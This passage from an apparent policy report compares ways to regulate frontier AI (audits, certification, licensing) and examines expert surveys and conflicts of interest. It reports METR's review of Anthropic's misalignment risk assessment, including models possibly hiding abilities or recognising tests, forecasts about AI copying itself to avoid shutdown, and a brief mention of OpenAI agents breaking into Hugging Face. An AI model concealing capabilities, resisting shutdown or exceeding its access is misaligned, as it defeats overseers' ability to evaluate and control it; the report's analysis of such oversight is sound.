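Timing would also be awkward. An auditor who visits Tarn in May cannot test a model that finishes training in June, and Tarn may change the model after releasing it in September. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, with new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. That makes sense for an audit meant to inform people. But if each review could also block a release, developers would face something close to the repeated approvals that critics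 of licensing dislike.

A legislature could instead require the auditor to report serious findings to a regulator, and let only the regulator stop the release. The company could challenge the regulator's decision in court. The regulator would still need officials who understand the report, but they would not have to do all the testing themselves.

### Four ways to organise audits

| Design | Who checks the developer | Who sets the standard | Why a developer would comply |
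|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators | Officials | The government | A legal duty, or a wish to keep officials' goodwill |
| Accredited auditors | Private or nonprofit auditors | A supervisory body, with government approval | A legal duty, or pressure from buyers and insurers |
| Regulatory markets | Competing private regulators with a government licence | The government sets goals, and each regulator writes its own rules | A legal duty to choose one of the regulators |
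| Ball's certification | Competing private bodies with a government licence | Each private body | Protection from some lawsuits |

A government evaluator doesn't depend on the developer for its income, and it can use classified information about attackers. The Commerce Department's CAISI tested GPT-5.6, and it also leads evaluations under agreements with three other companies (giga.law, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). But the summer's disputes showed that thin staffing and secrecy can weaken government testing. In a September letter to President Trump, published by ARI (2026), policy advocates asked the administration to release its framework for reviewing frontier models.

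Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, proposed regulatory markets to combine public goals with private expertise. She applied the idea to AI in 2019 with Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set a goal, such as a maximum acceptable risk that a model helps someone carry out a major cyberattack. It would then license private regulators and require each developer to hire one. Tarn might choose a regulator that monitors its models automatically over one that sends inspectors, because automatic monitoring costs less and interrupts its work less often. The government would check whether each regulator's clients met the goal, and withdraw the regulator's licence if they did not.

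Competition rewards regulators for finding cheaper ways to reach the same level of safety, but it also rewards leniency if the government can't measure the result. Officials can count car crashes each year and notice that one regulator's clients have too many, but they can't wait for several AI catastrophes to find out which regulator is careless. For the gravest risks, Hadfield's system therefore depends on the same tests and near-miss reports that officials would need if they regulated developers directly.

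Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also wants several licensed private bodies, but would let developers choose whether to join. Each body would publish safety and security standards, certify developers that met them, and audit those developers once a year. A certified developer could not be sued in tort for harm caused by someone else's misuse of its model. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdrew its certificate. The government would periodically audit the private bodies and could revoke the licence of any that ignored violations.

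Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone, whose providers generally don't pay when a customer uses them to commit a crime. He worries that judges and juries without expertise would otherwise write the first safety standards for AI, and that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months. He notes that only about half of the money from US tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the government's scheme for vaccine injuries.

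These figures support a compensation fund, but Ball's outline doesn't include one. If Tarn held a certificate, the patients injured in the hospital attack would have to prove at least gross negligence to recover anything from Tarn. They could sue the gang if it were caught. Weil would object that Tarn would then have little financial reason to do more to prevent misuse than the certifier required. Ball would answer that the certifier can require a higher standard of care than a jury would, and can do so before anyone gets hurt.

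Ball's incentive depends on how much the lawsuits it removes would cost a developer. If Tarn expects to lose $10 million a year in misuse cases and certification costs $3 million, it will join. If it expects to lose only $1 million because victims can rarely trace an attack to its model, it won't. Ball's scheme would therefore work better under strict liability than under rules that make developers hard to sue, even though Ball distrusts liability.

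### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR's October 2026 review is a useful test of what an outsider can learn. It concerned a section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) about misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe in this way, but acknowledged that they might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed or might recognise tests more often than it thought.

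In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested.

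An outside reviewer can therefore do more than approve or reject a company's conclusion. The reviewers found a different reason for it, which was that the models lacked ability. A model that is safe only for that reason becomes less safe as developers improve it, so a judgement about July's models is weak evidence about next year's.

The review also had limits. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". They could assess whether the evidence supported the argument, but they could not have discovered an incident that the report left out. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The veto still matters because outsiders can't tell how many critical reviews a company with that power has suppressed. At least some criticism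 does get published. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

In November, with its new access, METR disagreed with Anthropic on a more specific point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. If a rule attached duties to that threshold, this disagreement could decide what the company had to do. A company that also judged for itself whether it had crossed the threshold would have decided the question in its own favour.

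### How a weak audit can mislead

Sceptics doubt that anyone can yet audit a frontier model well. METR tested Mythos 5 but could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, because it had too few hard tasks. It still judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgement rested partly on past trends and on evidence from Anthropic.

A weak audit could even leave people worse off than no audit. Imagine 100 developers, ten of which have a serious hidden flaw. An audit that catches half the flaws and never fails a safe company would pass 95 developers, and about 5 percent of those would be flawed. An audit that catches nine in ten flaws would pass 91, and about 1 percent would be flawed. The two certificates might look identical. If an insurer treats the weak one like the strong one, it will charge too little and ask too few questions.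 If the certificate also protects the developer from lawsuits, as Ball proposes, people harmed by a flaw the audit missed could find it harder to sue.

The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues suggest would reduce this danger by showing how thorough an audit was. METR does something similar by disclosing the limits of its reviews. The sceptics' objection is therefore strongest against a simple certificate that a company has passed, and much weaker against a law that gives auditors access and makes them publish what they checked, what they could not check and what the company removed. Even an immature audit of this kind can reveal that a company's safety case is weaker than it looked.

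### The White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, pledging, in Anthropic's description, to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". The accord had no deadlines until officials met the companies on 3 December. By 31 December, each company must hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance, according to Stan.

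The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. The commitment to hire an auditor also leaves the main disputes open, because a company could meet it by hiring an accredited firm to examine its whole operation or by paying a friendly consultant to read one report. Anthropic may already have met the December deadline through its arrangement with METR.

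Signing the accord is therefore weak evidence that a company would accept a compulsory audit. Tarn could sign it and still oppose the Illinois law, which makes access compulsory and imposes fines. The six companies will show more about their attitude to scrutiny by whether they let their new auditors publish unwelcome findings than by whether they hire them by December 31.

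## The beliefs behind the disagreements

Bengio and Ball both helped write the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues, but they disagree about licensing. Differences like this often come from broader beliefs about AI and government rather than from the details of a bill. Five such beliefs recur in the arguments over all four instruments. The table shows which way each belief would shift a person's position, all else being equal.

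| Belief | Licensing | Strict liability | Compute thresholds | Mandatory audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is likely and near | For | For, but not as the only safeguard | For, as a filter that works today | For |
| The state is competent and can be trusted with the power | Strongly for | Less need for it | For, because officials can keep them up to date | For, perhaps with officials as auditors |
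| Testers can measure dangerous capabilities | For | Slightly for, because insurers can price the risk | Against, because a capability threshold fits better | For |
| Concentrated control of AI is itself a grave danger | Usually against | Mixed | For, if high enough to spare small developers | For, if only large developers need them |
| Lawmakers should act before the evidence is firm | For | Slightly for | For | For, even with imperfect auditors |

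These are inferences from the published arguments. No researcher has asked the same experts about all five beliefs and all four instruments, so nobody knows how well the beliefs predict a particular person's position.

The effect of one belief can also depend on another. An expert who doubts that anyone can measure dangerous capabilities may oppose licensing, because officials would be guessing. If she also wants lawmakers to act before the evidence is firm, the same doubt becomes a reason to refuse permission until the tests improve.

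People who fear concentrated power differ over whose power they fear. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about the leading companies, and the Center for American Progress worries about an unchecked president. Someone who fears the companies more than the government might want licences to restrain them. Strict liability has mixed effects because it makes the leading companies pay for harm but may also make it hard for small developers to get insurance.

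### The same fear of AI, a different view of the state

Suppose two experts, Rosa and Karl, both think a model like Tarn's has a 2 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, an expected loss of $2 billion. They also agree that a government review before release would cost $300 million in delay. Rosa thinks officials would catch a dangerous model 60 percent of the time, so the review would prevent $1.2 billion of expected damage, and she supports it. Karl thinks they would catch it 10 percent of the time, so he expects the review to prevent only $200 million of damage, less than it would cost.

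Karl takes the danger as seriously as Rosa does. He would support the review if he thought officials could catch more than 15 percent of dangerous models. Since he doesn't, he may prefer private auditors, as Ball does.

Rosa could also change sides even if she still trusted the officials' skill. Suppose she came to believe there was a 5 percent chance that the government would misuse the review, for instance to punish a political opponent, and that the misuse would cost $20 billion. That adds $1 billion to the review's expected cost, so the review is no longer worth having.

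A high enough estimate of the risk outweighs doubts about the state. If Karl thought the chance of disaster was 20 percent, even officials who caught only one dangerous model in ten would prevent $2 billion of expected damage. These doubts therefore matter most to people with moderate estimates of the risk.

People with very different forecasts can also support similar measures. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint essay by Kapoor, Narayanan, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, and several people who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The *AI 2027* authors gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They all agreed that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors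 should regularly evaluate frontier systems during and after training, and that governments need more technical expertise. They did not say whether the law should make the audits compulsory, so their agreement may not extend to a bill like the one in Illinois.

### How many experts expect a catastrophe?

Some of the most alarming estimates come from the MIT study of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In autumn 2025, the experts assessed 24 risks over the next five years. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

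If companies and governments added no new safeguards, the panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The estimate was 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities, 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18 percent for the centralisation of power. With "pragmatic" safeguards, only five risks stayed above 10 percent, though all 24 stayed above 5 percent. Dangerous capabilities and weapons both fell to about 12 percent, so the experts thought precautions could almost halve the likelihood of the gravest risks. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the safeguards, so one expert may have imagined licences and another voluntary testing.

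The definition of catastrophe was also broad. A cyberattack that cost $101 billion and killed nobody would count. Forecasters in tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 percent. Because many of the 18 risks overlap, adding their probabilities would not give the chance that at least one catastrophe will happen.

The experts rated only risks in their own fields, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings. Someone who has spent a career on biological weapons may know the most about them but also worry about them more than most people do. Some panellists had volunteered, and worried people may have been more likely to do so. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

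AI researchers in general sound much calmer. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 people who had published AI papers and asked what one thing worried them most. Of the 3,718 who wrote an answer, 3.4 percent named existential risk, such as human extinction. Larger shares named malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) or jobs (7.1 percent). Another 4 percent named alignment and control, which many safety researchers see as the source of existential risk, so the share worried about existential risk depends partly on how the survey team sorted the answers.

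These results are compatible with the Delphi study. A researcher who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction and is certain that AI will spread misinformation might name misinformation as her main worry, but would seem alarmed if asked how likely extinction is. The timing also differs, since O'Donovan and colleagues collected their answers in June and July 2024, before reasoning models arrived, as Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out.

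Researchers give higher figures when asked directly about extinction. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, asked 2,778 of them in 2023. The median answer was a 5 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that alarmed researchers did not inflate this figure by being more likely to respond. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent.

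That is good evidence against one kind of bias, but the questions may have suggested danger. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them for this reason.

AI Impacts in turn criticises the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues for a response rate of only 4 percent, while they report 7.6 percent. Both figures are correct, because about 7.6 percent of the 99,516 people invited started the survey but only 4.3 percent gave usable answers. AI Impacts had a response rate of 15 percent, partly because it paid people.

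A more extreme example shows how much the choice of respondents matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the AI Impacts question for an audience at Harvard and reports a median answer of about 50 percent before the event, ten times the researchers' figure. The wording had changed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend.

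### Tool or agent?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who worked on AI or had published on it, and 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that people might fail to control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

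These views were correlated with how soon people wanted artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at science than the best human scientists. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who wanted it soon rated the claim about switching AI off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it. But some respondents must have held views from both camps, because 43 percent thought people overstated catastrophic risks and 77 percent said technical researchers should be concerned about them.

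Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 percent thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so those familiar with the literature may have been worried before they read it.

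The link is also weak. Familiarity with another safety concept, the idea that AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks. Familiarity therefore accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief (the square of the correlation). Field also had respondents read a short passage about AI, which for some covered its dangers, and their views barely changed. More education might correct some misunderstandings, but it probably wouldn't end the disagreement.

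Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, too few to represent that group. Field also asked when people wanted advanced AI, but didn't ask which laws they favoured. Someone who sees AI as a tool might still want strict liability for it, as many people do for cars.

### Facts, forecasts and values

Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could investigate now. To find out whether testers can measure dangerous capabilities, a developer could train 20 models, hide a dangerous ability in ten of them, and ask independent teams to find those ten. If the teams found nine and raised few false alarms, critics would have less reason to say that a licensing authority couldn't judge a model. If they found only five, supporters of licensing would have to explain why passing such a test is good evidence that a model is safe.

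The state's competence is also partly a factual question. An agency could publish its judgement of each model before release, and outsiders could later compare these judgements with incidents and independent tests. Rosa and Karl would learn more from fifty such reviews than from another argument about whether officials are clever enough. The government could have started this record with its reviews of Fable and GPT-5.6 in summer 2026, but it did not publish the results.

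Researchers could check whether licences concentrate power in a few companies by counting the developers just behind the frontier before and after a licensing law. A count would not show whether a future government will abuse its powers, because that is a forecast, or whether power is more dangerous in the hands of companies or officials, because that depends partly on values.

Forecasts of catastrophe are the hardest to test because the events may be decades away. In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong records. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, they spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe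 by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

One of the most useful questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant. That average includes the possibility that the tests find nothing. In an illustration by the Forecasting Research Institute, a sceptic who starts at 1 percent rises to 3.4 percent if a warning sign appears, still far below the worried participant's 25 percent, and falls to 0.4 percent if it doesn't.

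The groups agreed that AI would probably surpass people at most economically valuable thinking by 2100, but disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A closely related dispute could be settled sooner. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* team, says the team's biggest disagreement with Kapoor and Narayanan is whether AI will begin a rapid cycle of improving itself within two to ten years. If AI takes over most AI research and progress doesn't speed up much, the team should become less worried, but if progress speeds up sharply, Kapoor and Narayanan should become more worried.

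Forecasts in this field can become outdated quickly. In the joint essay in Asterisk, both sides expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries on its own. AI-generated mathematics has already made that forecast outdated.

The participants in the 2023 project also differed over how well society would respond to dangerous AI. A person's estimate of the risk therefore depends partly on their view of governments. Someone who expects officials to respond badly may fear catastrophe more and trust licensing less, which is one reason people who are more afraid don't always support licensing more.

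Whether to act before the evidence is firm depends more on values, although arithmetic can settle some cases. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the bar for taking a possible catastrophe seriously should be low. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $500 billion disaster. It is worth taking if the chance is above 0.4 percent, because 0.004 × 0.5 × $500 billion is $1 billion. A person who puts the chance at 1 percent and one who puts it at 25 percent should both support it. A sceptic in the 2023 project likewise said that a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance.

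But if the precaution cost $50 billion, it would be worth taking only above a 20 percent chance of disaster, and the two people would disagree. This helps explain why people with very different fears can agree on incident reports and audits but are divided over licences, which can delay or stop a release.

Values still matter when nobody can reliably estimate the risk. One person may think it reckless to wait for better evidence, while another may think it wrong to restrict people because of a guess. Evidence can't show which of them is right, but it can make their disagreement less important. If reviews turned out to take two weeks instead of six months, restrictions would be much less of a burden, and the person who dislikes them might accept them.

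### Could scientists reach a consensus?

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford thinks AI researchers should try to settle some of these questions together, and proposes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, organise the effort. Many researchers produce evidence, and the International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, summarises it. But when the paper was written, before the UN set up a scientific panel on AI, no established body was helping scientists work out what they agreed on.

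The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate experts, and the panel chooses authors from a range of countries and disciplines. The authors meet repeatedly and discuss the evidence instead of voting on it. If they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities, and the report can include dissenting views. Governments edit the summary line by line, but scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science.

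NeurIPS could start with a permanent working group, a special category for policy papers, or debates with surveys before and after. Bommasani suggests two topics, the first being which tests of AI models are reliable and what they cost. The EU's AI Act requires tests that reflect the "state of the art", but scientists haven't agreed on which tests those are. The second topic is which criteria should trigger legal duties, including combinations of compute and test results. These are good choices because much of the dispute is about facts. Scientists could establish how well compute predicts dangerous abilities and leave legislators to decide how much regulation the danger justifies.

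Discussion may clarify a dispute without ending it. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory held. Knowing that would help a legislator even if neither side changed its mind.

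NeurIPS also depends heavily on the AI industry for money, and people from the industry help run it. Bommasani would manage this with conflict-of-interest rules like those for peer review. A reviewer can step aside from a colleague's paper, but it is harder to find researchers with no stake in a statement that affects the whole industry.

The main difficulty is that a search for consensus can hide the most serious risks. Critics of the IPCC argue that it concentrates on expected outcomes, where its scientists can agree on numbers, and plays down extreme ones. Bommasani acknowledges this and adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave much higher figures. A consensus report that gave only the median would leave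 that minority out. To decide on the $50 billion precaution, which is worth taking only if the risk is above 20 percent, a legislator would need to know how many scientists put the risk that high, and why.

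## How independent the independent experts are

A panel of experts is a fair comparison for a company's objection only if its members gain nothing from the answer they give. An expert with no job, equity or contract at an AI company may still depend on one for research grants, free computing or a future job. Others depend on charities whose money comes from AI shares. These ties are common, and some push experts towards supporting regulation.

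### What an expert might gain or lose

An author's salary is usually the easiest financial tie to find, but readers can miss it if they check only a paper's publisher. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a RAND paper, has three co-authors who work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to frontier developers and governments. They disclosed that several of the paper's recommendations, such as auditing protocols for AI companies, could expand the market for Irregular's services. This gives them a financial interest in more oversight.

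Experts' shareholdings are harder to see. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI experts hold equity in frontier developers. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. A researcher who leaves Anthropic for a university this winter could therefore arrive with most of her wealth in its shares.

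Some experts don't know about their own ties to AI companies. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

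Evaluators can hardly avoid ties to AI companies, because they need access to the models they test. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, but it uses a significant amount of free model access. Its head, Barnes, has listed this access among METR's conflicting incentives. When Barnes wrote that, METR still accepted donations from some of those employees. OpenAI also gave free ChatGPT and Codex access to MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. MATS values this access at $120,000 for 2026 on its *Financial Transparency* page.

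Dean Ball disclosed that OpenAI would be his next employer, but few people disclose a job they only hope to get. Many academics can realistically hope for a job in industry. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites an estimate that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions move to industry.

### How much AI research the industry pays for

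Estimates of industry funding differ widely, mostly because researchers count different things. Gnewuch and Ruas searched the acknowledgements of papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded about 10 percent of those published between 2018 and 2022, while public bodies and nonprofits funded about 51 percent. The true figures are probably higher, since authors don't always name their funders.

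*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's, estimated that 58 percent of AI ethics faculty at four leading universities had received money from large technology companies at some point in their careers. *Big Tech Companies Impact on Research* (2022) repeats this figure.

The two results are compatible. If each paper had an independent 10 percent chance of industry funding, a professor who wrote eight papers would have a 57 percent chance of industry funding for at least one (1 − 0.9⁸). But a small grant from ten years ago is a weak reason to doubt her views on licensing today. Neither study focuses on the law professors and policy researchers who make many of the arguments about frontier AI rules.

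Disclosure statements don't reliably reveal recent ties either. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 articles in leading journals for links to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. In 49 percent, at least one author had a tie within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years, but only 20 percent mentioned any link to industry. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had such a tie.

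The 49 percent figure overstates financial dependence because it includes authors who had only collaborated with a company's employees. But public records missed most of the funding. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared these records with the CVs of academic editors, only 14 percent of the years of company funding appeared in both. AI policy researchers may disclose more than social media researchers do, but we can't assume they do.

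Free computing may also affect which models researchers study. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, analysed 104,226 papers and found that those supported by industry cloud credits were less likely to use models with downloadable weights. The credits may not have caused this, since researchers who already wanted to use closed models may have been more likely to apply for credits. But an expert who knows mainly closed models, and needs a company's permission to keep using them, may see a rule about published weights differently from one who works with open models.

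### Charities that depend on AI shares

Some nonprofits that take no money from AI companies depend on donors who have invested in those companies. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits and was an early investor in Anthropic, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). In early 2025 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit so they would not personally profit from selling them. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell which organisations might benefit from the shares.

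Most of the money donated by the foundation Coefficient Giving came from the couple's Facebook fortune. The foundation gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of the two organisations that OpenAI brought in to analyse its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, the journalist Ben Smith (2026) calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to handle much of the new giving from AI fortunes. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, denies that it is the "Anthropic Foundation".

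TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that the budget for independent scrutiny increasingly depends on AI companies' valuations, and would shrink in a crash just as the case for scrutiny grew stronger. For example, Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the price of the company's stock market debut. A 10 percent fall in the share price would cut that pledge by about $11 billion.

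A charity that hopes for some of this money has a reason to avoid harming Anthropic. It might still support regulation, because a law that burdened Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic could increase the donations. Donors can also speak against their own financial interests, as Moskovitz has by saying that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

### The same questions for campaigners and sceptics

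Funders can bias a field without anyone lying. Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain that a company can support researchers whose topics and methods already tend to produce results it likes. A foundation that fears AI can likewise support people who share its fear.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict rules, so anyone on its policy staff who decided that those rules did more harm than good would be contradicting their employer. A scholar at a think tank that opposes regulation and takes corporate money would face similar pressure if she came to favour licensing. But donors don't always get their way. Brookings published Tom Wheeler's case against a proposal that Microsoft, one of its donors, supported.

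For both kinds of organisation, a legislator can ask who pays an expert and whether the money would continue if the expert reached the opposite conclusion. A tenured professor with a company grant might look more independent by this test than a campaigner who has never taken money from an AI company.

### Who answered the surveys

Experts recognise that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. In the OECD survey, that statement scored 1.54 out of a possible 2, the second-highest rating of all. But that survey and the earlier ones included people with ties of their own.

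In the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, company staff supported the proposed practices most, but academics also clearly favoured them, so the broad agreement didn't depend on company staff.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), the survey of 27 measures, had the opposite imbalance. Three of the six researchers who ran it, including the lead author, worked at the Future of Life Institute. Of the 303 experts invited, 76 replied. About 6 of 52 people from industry replied, compared with about 30 of 103 from nonprofits. People from industry therefore made up 17.2 percent of those invited but only 7.9 percent of those who replied, while the share from nonprofits rose from 34 to 39.5 percent.

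The shortage of industry respondents probably didn't change the main result on audits. Nine more industry replies would have brought industry's share of respondents roughly up to its share of invitations. Support for audits ranged from 62 to 87 percent, depending on the kind of harm, and would have fallen only to about 55 to 78 percent even if all nine had rejected them. The selection of the other respondents could matter more, because Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the strong response from AI safety experts may have overrepresented the people most worried about AI.

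Schuett and colleagues report that the OECD survey's private-sector participants, about a fifth of the sample, averaged −0.167 on whether regulators should use compute thresholds to identify systems for further scrutiny. The other participants averaged 0.788. If Tarn opposes this use of compute, 0.788 is a fairer comparison than the overall average of 0.68, and it makes Tarn's position look less popular.

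However, that comparison probably involved few people. All five private-sector averages that Schuett and colleagues report in it could come from 12 people giving whole-number ratings. The averages for everyone else are consistent with a group of 33. If those were the group sizes, one private-sector participant moving from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" would have raised that group's average from −0.167 to zero.

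Researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI helped write all three surveys, so the surveys aren't fully independent checks on one another, even where the respondents differed.

### Fifty-nine people at one summit

Experts with no financial stake can still be a poor sample of expert opinion. In February 2026, organisers surveyed people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. Fifty-nine of them agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, five times the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked a similar question. Forty-three of the 59 wanted the field to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to seize power.

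One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, given them reading by the best-known people in the same circle, and then presented their answers as agreement among the field's leaders. The critic guessed that this circle represented only about 30 percent of thinking on the subject. An organiser accepted that the guests had been selected for a shared outlook, but said that many had probably answered before seeing the reading.

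The guests' estimates of the risk still ranged from 5 to 95 percent, so the choice of guests seems to have affected the average more than the range. A second critic named five schools of thought, including campaigners for a pause and academic machine learning researchers, and suggested checking whether the organisers had invited each school's strongest critics of the consensus. One attendee thought about half of the five schools were decently represented.

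The survey is useful evidence of what people in this circle believe. But if none of the 59 respondents supported a company's objection, that would be weak evidence about whether informed people elsewhere could accept it.

### A fairer comparison group

Excluding everyone with a tie would remove many of the people who know the subject best. In the social media study, authors with six or more articles in the leading journals almost always had a link to industry. It is more practical to require experts to disclose their ties, to report results separately for different groups, and to count independent clusters of opinion.

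A survey of policy experts could use the disclosure form in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which covers funding, free computing or model access, past and present jobs, shares, and relatives at companies with an interest in AI. Researchers must disclose a tie even if they think it didn't affect their work. One researcher reported a public grant that had paid about $70 for model access. The survey could also cover job offers and the shareholdings of each expert's main funders, and its organizers could publish the totals for each group without naming anyone.

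Separating experts by whether they have company ties can change the conclusion. Suppose 60 of 100 experts agree with Tarn that audits should wait until auditors have accreditation. If 36 of the 40 experts with company ties agree, but only 24 of the 60 without them, Tarn's position has 40 percent support among the people whose views matter most for the comparison. That minority is still large enough to show that an informed person without a stake can hold Tarn's position. The survey should also separate out experts tied to campaign groups or auditing firms, since they may have reasons to want audits sooner.

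Counting clusters corrects for people who share the same influences. Statisticians use a formula for this:

effective number of opinions = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of people, m is the number in each cluster, and r measures how similar opinions within a cluster are, from 0 (no more similar than opinions in different clusters) to 1 (identical). If r is 0.3, 59 people in a single cluster provide only about as much information as three independent experts, while 60 people in five clusters of 12 provide about as much as 14.

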